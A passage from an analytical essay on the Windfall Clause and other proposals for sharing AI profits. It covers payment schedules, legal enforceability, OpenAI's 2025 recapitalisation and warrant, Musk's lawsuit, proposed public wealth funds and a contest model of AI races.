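| $2.5 billion (a developer in the price war) | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.317 trillion (one of three comfortable rivals) | $34 billion | 2.6% |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% |
| $3.95 trillion (the lone developer) | $561 billion | 14% |

The three comfortable rivals together earn as much as the lone developer, but they would pay about $102 billion in total, less than a fifth of the lone developer's payment. Under the schedule, payments depend much more on the size of the largest firm than on the total profit from AI. This follows from the researchers' aim of dealing with extreme concentration, but it means that a fairly comfortable oligopoly could keep nearly all of its profits. In the price war, the distributor would get nothing, even if AI had put just as many people out of work.

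### Why directors could lawfully sign

Company directors must act in the company's interest, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars needs a legal defence. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, where more large American companies incorporate than in any other state. Courts there rarely second-guess business decisions, but they require charitable gifts to be "reasonable". As a guide, they have used the federal limit on tax deductions for donations, which is 10 percent of a company's taxable income.

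The researchers argued that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it, not by what the company pays decades later. As precedent, they cited stock options like Zuckerberg's, which directors may lawfully grant because the options are worth little at the time.

The researchers also expected signing to benefit the firm early on, by winning goodwill from customers, helping with recruitment and reducing the risk that governments would seize its assets or tax it heavily. They cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one.

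The size of the eventual payments may be less of a legal problem than *The Windfall Clause* suggests. Under its schedule, a signatory would pay less than 10 percent of its profit until that profit reached about 1.9 percent of GWP, or $2.3 trillion today. Even at 10 percent of GWP, it would pay only about 18 percent. In the one Delaware case on the question, the parties disagreed about whether a company's gift to a museum amounted to 7 percent of its net income or to 15 to 17 percent, and the court approved a settlement without deciding which figure was right. So a Delaware court has already tolerated a gift about as large, relative to profit, as a typical windfall payment would be. But one unpublished opinion about a museum is a weak precedent, and a judge might react quite differently to a payment of $561 billion.

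### What shorter forecasts do to the argument

The expected cost of the pledge rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely and closer in time. The next table keeps the example's payment of $488.12 billion a year and discounts it at 10 percent by the usual method.

| Years until the windfall | 1% chance | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (as in the 2019 example) | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $32 billion |
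| 20 | $8 billion | $80 billion | $239 billion |
| 10 | $21 billion | $207 billion | $621 billion |
| 5 | $33 billion | $333 billion | $1 trillion |

The cost in the bottom right corner is more than 900 times the cost in the top left. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote that signing would not breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent", and they called the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. This also creates a selection problem, since the pledge is cheapest for the firms least likely ever to pay.

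A director who signed today could still make a decent case for the pledge. In the example, it always takes a little under 10 percent of what the firm would earn in the windfall, and its expected cost rises only because the firm is worth more. A chief executive can also tell investors that AGI is two years away without implying that the company will earn $1.2 trillion a year, because most of the value could go to customers in a price war. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must already weigh a public purpose, which should give them more freedom than directors of the ordinary companies the researchers had in mind.

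Shorter forecasts weaken a pledge much less if the firm has already made it. By analogy with Delaware's statute of limitations, shareholders generally have three years from the signing of a contract to challenge it, and continued payments under the contract do not restart the clock. The Windfall Clause report cites a case in which a company chartered seven ships for ten years in 1986, shareholders sued in 1990, and the court held that they were too late. A firm that had signed a Windfall Clause when the report came out in January 2020 would therefore have been fairly safe from such suits by early 2023, before most investors took AGI seriously.

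### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors and left the choice open.

A panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to the projects that improved human welfare most for the money. The managers would come from different countries, more than one of them would have to approve each grant, and they could not fund projects that mainly helped their own nation. An outside party would have a contractual right to sue them for misusing the money. For an ordinary American charity, usually only a state attorney general can do that, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

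The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could pay out the money or invest it for future generations. There could be several trusts in different countries in case a government seized one. The trust might also buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors and make the plan more attractive to them.

Under the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would finance teams that apply AI to shared goals such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. One team might work on health and another on infrastructure. The oversight body could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

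The choice involves a trade-off between doing the most good per dollar and giving everyone a stake. An equal split of $171 billion among some 8.3 billion people would come to about $21 each, and the lone developer's $561 billion would come to $68. If only the poorest tenth of humanity received the larger sum, each person would get about $680, a great deal to someone living on a few dollars a day. The researchers doubted that cash should be the whole plan, because the charity evaluator GiveWell had found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash.

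Control of the money may also affect the race to build AGI. Sharing the prize could calm the race, as in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that letting chief executives spend the money could intensify the race.

### Why not just tax the windfall?

O'Keefe and colleagues agreed with much of the case for taxation, including that elected governments have more legitimacy than a private fund and better means of making firms pay. A private contract cannot stop a government from taxing a signatory, and the researchers suggested that an independent body could release a firm from the pledge if a well-designed global tax replaced it.

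*The Windfall Clause* defends its proposal as a more practical way to begin than taxation, since it requires the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority. It also points out that national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. If the leading AI firm were American, a tax on its profits would go mainly to Americans, while poorer countries with no such firm to tax would depend on American generosity.

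The international argument still holds, but the political one is now much weaker. Schena (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support in a survey may never become law, but the public now seems willing to go much further than firms have offered to go.

With either a tax on profits or the Windfall Clause, the money may arrive long after workers' wages fall. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist selling AI that replaces some workers. When adoption begins, AI is only slightly better than the people it replaces, so the monopolist earns very little, but those workers' wages fall immediately. Roughly, if AI is 10 percent past the point at which adoption becomes profitable, wage losses are on the scale of 10 percent and profit is on the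 scale of 10 percent squared, or 1 percent. Even a 100 percent tax on the profit could not compensate the workers until AI had become much more productive. The Clause would take longer still to compensate them, because serious payments begin only when profit reaches 1 percent of GWP and take only a fifth of the profit above that. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that people would need other policies for harms that arrive without a windfall.

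*The Windfall Clause* also considers relying on competition law to break up an AI monopoly. American law forbids anticompetitive conduct but not monopoly itself, so a firm that gained its monopoly by building the best system might not have broken the law. A break-up would also shrink the payments, as the example of the three rivals shows.

### Ways to avoid paying

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look hard for ways to avoid paying. "The Windfall Clause" argues that moving profits to a subsidiary would not work, because the schedule counts the profits of the whole group. The firm also could not lawfully pay everything to shareholders before paying the distributor, because dividends must come from what remains after a company has accounted for its debts.

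Selling the technology to a firm that has not signed would not help shareholders either, because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose a version of the Clause takes two thirds of profits and the technology is worth $9 trillion. If the signatory keeps it, its shareholders get $3 trillion. If the signatory sells it for $6 trillion, they get $2 trillion. They gain from selling only if a buyer pays more than the technology is worth.

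That reply assumes everyone knows the value of what the firm is selling. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, points out that a developer could sell or license an early version of the technology to a good-faith buyer before it had produced a windfall. On the illustrative schedule, a developer that made $1 trillion from such a sale would owe $8.8 billion. The buyer would owe nothing on the trillions it later earned, because it had not signed the clause.

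Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at an organisation also called the Windfall Trust, thinks the original design is probably inadequate. In *The Missing Institution* she writes that firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and so put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. Reinvestment is the hardest to police because it is often good business. A firm about to report a profit of $2 trillion could spend another $800 billion on research. If accountants counted all of that as a cost in the same year, the firm's payment would drop from $171 billion to $10.8 billion, a saving equal to about a fifth of the research spending.

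O'Keefe and colleagues left the accounting rules for later, but they wanted firms to be able to reinvest. They saw promise in a schedule based on a firm's stock market value, which managers cannot easily lower without angering shareholders. Under such a schedule, however, a firm could owe money even if it had made no profit.

### Could anyone enforce the pledge?

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised a more basic doubt in 2020 about whether the pledge could be enforced. O'Keefe published the critique in 2022, with Leike's permission, as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a signatory that earned $11 trillion in a year and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the pledge. The people drafting the contract today might have a budget of $10 million, so their contract would have to withstand a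 legal attack with a million times as much funding.

Leike looked for past lawsuits in which one side had outspent the other by anything close to a million to one. When American states sued the tobacco companies and won $206 billion, the states' lawyers' fees exceeded $8 billion, so the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defence to reach that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners still lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether the legal system would hold up at a million to one.

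His figures are too high for the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. With GWP at $120 trillion, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $1.97 trillion and have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The ratio would still be about 200,000 to one.

A commenter on the post, Brad West, objected that legal spending has diminishing returns, because the judge and the evidence eventually matter more than another team of lawyers. Leike noted a reply from the researcher Richard Ngo that the people due to receive the money would have just as much reason to spend heavily, if they could raise the funds.

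O'Keefe took a similar view and was "not very sold" on the critique. He thought the worst design would make the claimants millions of individuals, who would struggle to organise a lawsuit, whereas one distributor or a handful would have the incentive and the ability to sue. He also wanted the contract to require the developer to pay the legal fees of anyone enforcing it, and to include terms that lenders often demand, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based. His preferred solution was to turn the right to payment into a security, a financial asset that investors can own and trade.

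O'Keefe's answer handles the cost of litigation fairly well. A distributor with even a 10 percent chance of winning $171 billion would hold a claim worth about $17 billion, and could probably sell part of it to pay for a strong legal team. The tobacco settlement is a partial precedent, since some states created financial products based on the payments they were due. His answer is weaker on the firm's power outside the courtroom. The 2020 report lists bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers among the ways such a firm might escape its obligation, and it suggests giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. The researchers conceded that whether the rule of law survives advanced AI is a much larger question than their contract.

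According to the law student's post, a firm could get out more cheaply, at least under English law, by breaking the contract. If a firm owes $171 billion, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a court would make it pay, and expects to spend $1 billion on lawyers, refusing to pay costs it about $104 billion on average. With the same debt and legal costs, and ignoring damage to its reputation, the firm would do better to pay only if the chance of enforcement were above 99 percent.

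The distributor's position would be weakest before the windfall arrived. If the developer sold its early technology, the distributor would have to prove how much it had lost, and English courts disregard losses that they consider "remote speculation". Much of the evidence would be in the developer's files. The courts can sometimes order a party to keep its promise, but not if the promise was a pure gift or if keeping it would break a contract with an innocent buyer.

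The student suggests several repairs. An agreed panel of experts could assess the loss, though the developer would press for AI sceptics on the panel. The distributor could promise something in return, so that the pledge was no longer a pure gift. The contract could also state that neither side regards a windfall as a remote possibility, though a court might strike that out as a penalty. Such a statement would also fit awkwardly with the Delaware argument, because the directors would be telling their shareholders that a windfall was improbable enough to make the pledge cheap and telling the distributor that it was probable enough to deserve compensation, though a 1 percent chance might satisfy both.

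The student's last suggestion is to promise shares, because English courts are more willing to order someone to deliver something unique than to pay money. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered shares because investors might prefer rivals that had not signed. A signatory that had pledged shares could raise money by selling new shares that ranked ahead of the distributor's.

### The Windfall Trust and other later designs

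The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, took up the idea of a trust that belongs to everyone. According to its report *The Windfall Trust*, the institute's staff worked on the legal structure, investment principles and payment rules, and were turning the project into a separate nonprofit by late 2024. They wanted the trust to create a minimum income for everyone in the world, starting with the poorest. An outline published by the Foresight Institute, *Windfall Trust*, lists legal forms worth studying, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and the waqf, a perpetual endowment in Islamic law. It also argues that the trust would be useful even without a windfall, as a system for paying a global basic income.

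The new organisation soon looked beyond voluntary pledges. Yelizarova proposes a global dividend and suggests several ways to fund it. The trust could own shares in AI firms, chipmakers and cloud providers. AI providers could require large companies that automate many jobs to pay into a global fund in exchange for continued access to advanced systems. Governments could tax the gains from AI and pass some of the money on. She acknowledges the weaknesses, including that nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits.

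As evidence that such dividends can work, she cites Alaska, which typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Both schemes divide existing income among a fairly small population. The Trust has also compiled a collection of policy ideas for governments, which it announced in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

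Others have changed the numbers. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Jason Valenti, a product manager who says he is not an economist, proposes a pledge that begins when a company's annual profits reach 0.25 percent of GWP. He puts that threshold at about $275 billion, though with GWP at $120 trillion it would be $300 billion. The rate would climb to 25 percent on profits above 1 percent of GWP.

Valenti's version would raise much more from firms with enormous profits that fall short of a windfall. A firm earning $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion on the 2020 schedule. If Valenti's rising rate averaged 10 percent between his two thresholds, the same firm would owe $70 billion. A firm earning $200 billion would owe nothing under his version but $0.8 billion on the 2020 schedule. A lower threshold for large payments makes the pledge more useful if several firms share the profits, but it also makes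 signing more expensive.

Valenti would add a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, a one-gigawatt site running all year would pay about $26 million. The fee would start now and would be hard to avoid, since a data centre cannot easily hide how much electricity it uses. But he expects it to raise only low billions of dollars in its first decade, too little to fund direct payments to people.

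### Has any firm signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. Valenti writes that the proposal has "mostly sat on the shelf", and the law student who was examining it under seven legal systems set the project aside in 2023. OpenAI helped fund the original report, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among proposals worth studying and piloting, which is not a commitment to adopt one.

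The closest thing to a Windfall Clause in 2026 came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In October, shortly before its stock market listing, the company said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Unlike a Windfall Clause, the commitment does not depend on extreme profits, so the fund could have money to spend even if Anthropic remained a company of ordinary size. But if Anthropic did earn a windfall, the fund would own the same 5 percent unless the company added more.

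The fund also lacks an independent distributor. Anthropic planned to set it up as a wholly owned company, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). A nonprofit foundation would have had to spend part of its money every year and publish its tax filings.

This may help explain why nobody has signed. The 2020 report proposed that firms make a promise that outsiders could enforce, in exchange for goodwill and some protection from hostile governments. A firm can get much of the goodwill from a fund that it controls. The protection only matters to a firm that expects governments to target its profits, and even then a government may not welcome the offer. According to the report, Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor turned it down because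 he did not want people to notice how big the profits were.

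## Shares in place of caps: OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation, founders' pledges and public funds

Anthropic's planned fund would own ordinary shares. OpenAI's nonprofit has also held ordinary shares since 28 October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped claims with stock in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, lost its right to everything above the caps. In return it received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that could give it more shares.

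### One dominant developer or many

OpenAI had announced a more drastic plan in December 2024, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and become a separate charity for health care, education and science. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the caps. Altman explained their removal in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published on 5 May, writing that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

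Altman's letter is OpenAI's most direct statement of what the cap assumed. It concerns the winner's share, one of the three parts of a concentrated prize. In 2019 he had worried that OpenAI might capture nearly all future value, and limiting investors' returns is a sensible precaution if one company might do that. Altman was recalling the cap's rationale six years later, when he wanted the cap removed, and OpenAI was already worried about racing against rivals in 2019. But the letter fits what he said at the time.

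His conclusion doesn't follow so easily from his premise. Any of the three comfortable rivals in the $500-task example would exceed OpenAI's caps within months, so removing the caps would cost the public a great deal of money. In the price war, no company gets near its caps, and investors would gain almost nothing from their removal. The number of rivals alone can't explain why anyone would remove the caps.

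Investors cared enough about the restructuring to make part of their funding conditional on it. The price of the new shares valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, when the known claims on it came to roughly $290 billion to $330 billion. People who pay that much expect profits beyond the caps. The columnist Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Can’t Have It Both Ways With the Money*, the day after the letter, that Altman's investors might be cheering the most.

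Rivals matter more directly when a company is raising money. Altman wrote in his letter that offering OpenAI's services to everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. By then investors could also buy into Anthropic or Musk's xAI, neither of which had a cap. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of a 30-fold return, and otherwise a total loss, would get back an average of $3 for each $1 put into ordinary shares, but only 70 cents with a 7x cap. A capped laboratory competing with uncapped ones would therefore have to sell its stakes at a very low price.

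On this reading, the cap did depend on OpenAI being dominant, because a company can sell capped stakes in large amounts only while investors have no comparable alternative. Altman did not mention this reason.

### From claims to shares

OpenAI did not publish a formula for the conversion. Altman had promised only that independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake. The table compares the 2023 claims with the split of shares in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

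| Holder | Part of the $275 billion in claims | Right to profit above the claims | Shares in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | 2% | All of it | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Microsoft | 33% | None | About 27% |
| Employees and other investors | 65% | None | 47% |

Microsoft's share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, in which new investors bought shares. That is close to its share of the old claims, though this may be a coincidence. The nonprofit's share rose from 2% to 26%, and in exchange it gave up everything in the second-to-last column.

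The next table shows what the nonprofit would have received under each set of terms if OpenAI had paid out a fixed sum over its lifetime. It assumes that every claim rose by 20 percent once, in January 2025, which brings total claims to $330 billion. It leaves out the warrant and any investors who joined after January 2023.

| Total payout | Nonprofit under the capped terms | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
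|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nothing | $2.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.7 billion | $26 billion |
| $330 billion | $7.3 billion | $86 billion |
| $436 billion | $113 billion | $113 billion |
| $852 billion | $529 billion | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares are worth more to the nonprofit than the caps at any payout below about $436 billion, and less above that. If Microsoft's $60 billion claim had been the only one to rise, the threshold would be about $380 billion. The recapitalisation therefore gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does well or only fairly well, and less if it earns an enormous fortune.

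### Why $852 billion is a poor test

Critics of the deal can point to the fifth row. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 percent stake is worth about $222 billion, while the old residual would have been worth about $522 billion, or $529 billion with the nonprofit's own listed claim. On these figures, the public seems to have lost about $300 billion.

That figure is stated much too confidently, partly because it leaves out the claims of investors who arrived after January 2023. If their returns were capped at 6x, the multiple Microsoft accepted that month, about $51 billion of new investment would have added enough claims to eliminate the whole difference. Amazon alone agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. The later investors' actual caps are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the true total.

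A valuation is also only what buyers would pay today for profits that might arrive over decades, and under the old terms the claims on those profits could grow in the meantime. If $852 billion grew at 15 percent a year for ten years before OpenAI paid out anything, there would be about $3.4 trillion to distribute. Claims of $330 billion growing at 20 percent a year would have reached $2 trillion, leaving the nonprofit about 41 percent of the total instead of 61 percent. If only Microsoft's $60 billion claim had grown, the nonprofit's part would have risen to about 81 percent.

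The most basic problem with the comparison is that $852 billion was a price for uncapped shares, and buyers would have paid less for capped ones. With less money, OpenAI would have bought fewer chips and might have fallen behind its rivals, so there is no reason to think it would have reached the same value. Nobody knows how much lower its value would have been. The comparison shows fairly well who gains at each level of success, but it can't show that the nonprofit is poorer today than it would have been under the caps.

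The Foundation's 26 percent stake can also shrink as OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in May 2026 that the stake was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That is about 23 percent of $852 billion, though the lawyers may have been rounding.

### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The Foundation's warrant brings it shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price has risen beyond that. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6 percent a year. Even if OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040 for the warrant to pay out.

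The number of shares a warrant yields depends on how far the share price rises above the exercise price. For example, a warrant to buy 100 shares at $10 each, granted when the shares trade at $1, gives the holder nothing if the price is $10 or less. At $11 the warrant is worth $100, or about nine shares. At $20 it is worth $1,000, or 50 shares, and at $100 it is worth $9,000, or 90 shares.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers, but a tax filing allows a rough estimate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that the filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion. Those rights are probably the warrant. If so, the standard option-pricing formula, with a 4 percent interest rate and annual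 share-price volatility of 50 to 70 percent, suggests that the warrant covers something like 8 to 14 percent of the company. Lower volatility would give a higher percentage.

Even with another 14 percentage points on top of its 26 percent, the Foundation would hold at most 40 percent of an OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars. Under the old terms, it would have had more than 90 percent if only the 2023 claims were paid first.

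Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed where the public might need caution. The worry has some basis, because the committee that can halt a release belongs to the Foundation. But as OpenAI describes the warrant, the payout depends on the share price at expiry, so a tenfold rise would pay the same whether it came slowly or quickly. The directors would be tempted to avoid anything that might lower the price in 2040, which could still include a cautious decision.

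### What the attorneys general asked for

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She opened a review of the deal in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to study it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar duty to protect charitable assets. Both agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

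Most of the conditions concern control. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and by October 2026 at least one more Foundation director had to give up any seat there.

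The company must also let the Foundation use its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI has to give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The money got much less attention in these documents. The California memorandum rests on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". It sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake and includes no protection against dilution. The attorneys general could take the view that their job was safety and that financial advisers should handle the money. But OpenAI had advertised the residual in the old structure as humanity's share, and the attorneys general let it go without publicly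 explaining what it had been worth.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, although its signatories had opposed the restructuring. Under the earlier plan, the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company. The statement welcomes the safety veto and the company's adoption of the Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. However, it notes that this promise does not legally bind the company because OpenAI left it out of the certificate of incorporation.

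Their main doubt was whether the Foundation would use its powers. All of its directors except Kolter initially sat on the company's board as well, so the people meant to supervise the company for the public would mostly be supervising themselves. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which could discourage directors from putting the mission first. Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

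Not For Private Gain also objected to the loss of the nonprofit's governance of AGI itself, which no share price measures. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. It now has a veto on safety grounds and the power to choose directors.

### What the Foundation can do with its shares

OpenAI's best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The residual came last in the payment order, and OpenAI was losing money, whereas a shareholder can sell some stock whenever there is a buyer. Selling ordinary shares would not weaken the control rights, which belong to a special class of stock.

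The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and ended the year as the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its spending has grown more slowly than its assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about a fortieth of 1 percent of its assets, although it had owned the shares for only two months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the Foundation approved another $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million of it.

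In October 2025 OpenAI announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical defences against the harm AI might do. Private foundations in the United States must generally spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it can spend more slowly.

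A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### The suit that might have undone it

Musk's lawsuit was the main attempt to have a court judge OpenAI's change from a charity to a business. He accused Altman and Brockman of using the $38 million he gave in OpenAI's first years to build a company that enriched them. He claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. According to The Decoder (2026), $134 billion was at stake.

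Musk's lawyer, Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that when he addressed the point that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business, he compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. The defence replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google, and that the nonprofit was now among the best funded in the world.

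On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk filed the case in 2024, so he broadly needed to show that he could not have known of the alleged wrongs before 2021 for the first claim and 2022 for the second. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims.

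Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date when the time limit for suing began was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

So the trial produced no ruling on whether a nonprofit may exchange an unlimited claim for a quarter of the shares, or whether OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair price. An outside distributor under a Windfall Clause could have sued to protect its payments. But the residual belonged to the nonprofit, whose board unanimously approved the exchange. The two officials who could have challenged the board had already agreed not to.

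### Pledges and public stakes

A promise made in shares rises and falls in value with the company, and nobody has to define AGI or a windfall. The next table applies this to one year's profit for developers from the $500-task example and for an ordinary large company that earns $200 billion. It assumes each company pays all its profit to shareholders. The last column shows the 2020 schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues.

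| Annual profit | 5% of the shares | 26% of the shares | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (price war) | $0.13 billion | $0.65 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $52 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $1.32 trillion (one of three rivals) | $66 billion | $342 billion | $34 billion |
| $3.95 trillion (lone developer) | $198 billion | $1.03 trillion | $561 billion |

A 5 percent stake pays more than the Windfall Clause until profits pass about $1.5 trillion a year. Unlike thresholds and caps, shares cost the giver something from the first day. That makes them a better sign that the giver is sincere, but also gives the giver a reason to hand over fewer of them.

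Founders can make such a promise without asking their investors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. A founder with 1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion would give away $8 billion, or $800 million if the company were worth $100 billion. The pledge takes nothing from other shareholders, so its total depends on how much of the company the founders still own. The founders can also give their shares away without losing their joint 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Critics of OpenAI fear roughly the reverse, that its nonprofit has formal power but may not use it.

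In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a version for the whole industry, a public wealth fund, in its 13-page policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. As The Next Web (2026) described it, AI companies would donate equity to the fund and citizens would receive the proceeds. Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription. By June, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 400 responses to it.

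On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Altman had been pressing the idea on the Trump administration for a year. Trump said in June that making the public partners "would be a beautiful thing". A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary". OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would.

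Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a stake ten times as large, 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies, through a one-time tax paid in stock. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that would cost $340 billion a year, or just under 5 percent of the fund. At the same payout rate, OpenAI's $42.6 billion would pay each American about $6 a year.

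Both plans would benefit only Americans, though OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity and the value of its shares depends partly on customers abroad. A fund that held 5 percent of every laboratory would at least profit whichever one won. The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so its 26 percent stake could end up worth very little if a rival took the whole market. Neither would do well in a price war that left every laboratory worth little.

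Public ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Axios pointed out that an administration with a stake in OpenAI would have that interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. If a delay cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The Foundation, whose safety committee can order the same delay, would lose about $22 billion.

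## Whether sharing the prize weakens the race to win it

Giving away part of an AGI fortune could weaken the race to win it as well as spread the money. Developers race partly because they expect the winner to keep most of the prize. If the winner had to share it, a rival would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

### A contest between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y on a prize worth V, the first expects to earn

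V × x / (x + y) − x

A firm should keep spending until an extra dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V × y / (x + y)² = 1, where V is the prize, x is the firm's spending and y is its rival's. Identical firms spend the same amount, so the condition becomes V / 4x = 1 and each spends V/4. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) notes that this is the standard result for a contest of this kind. If the prize is $1 trillion, each firm spends $250 billion. Together they spend half the value of the prize, but each has the same chance of winning as if both had spent one dollar.

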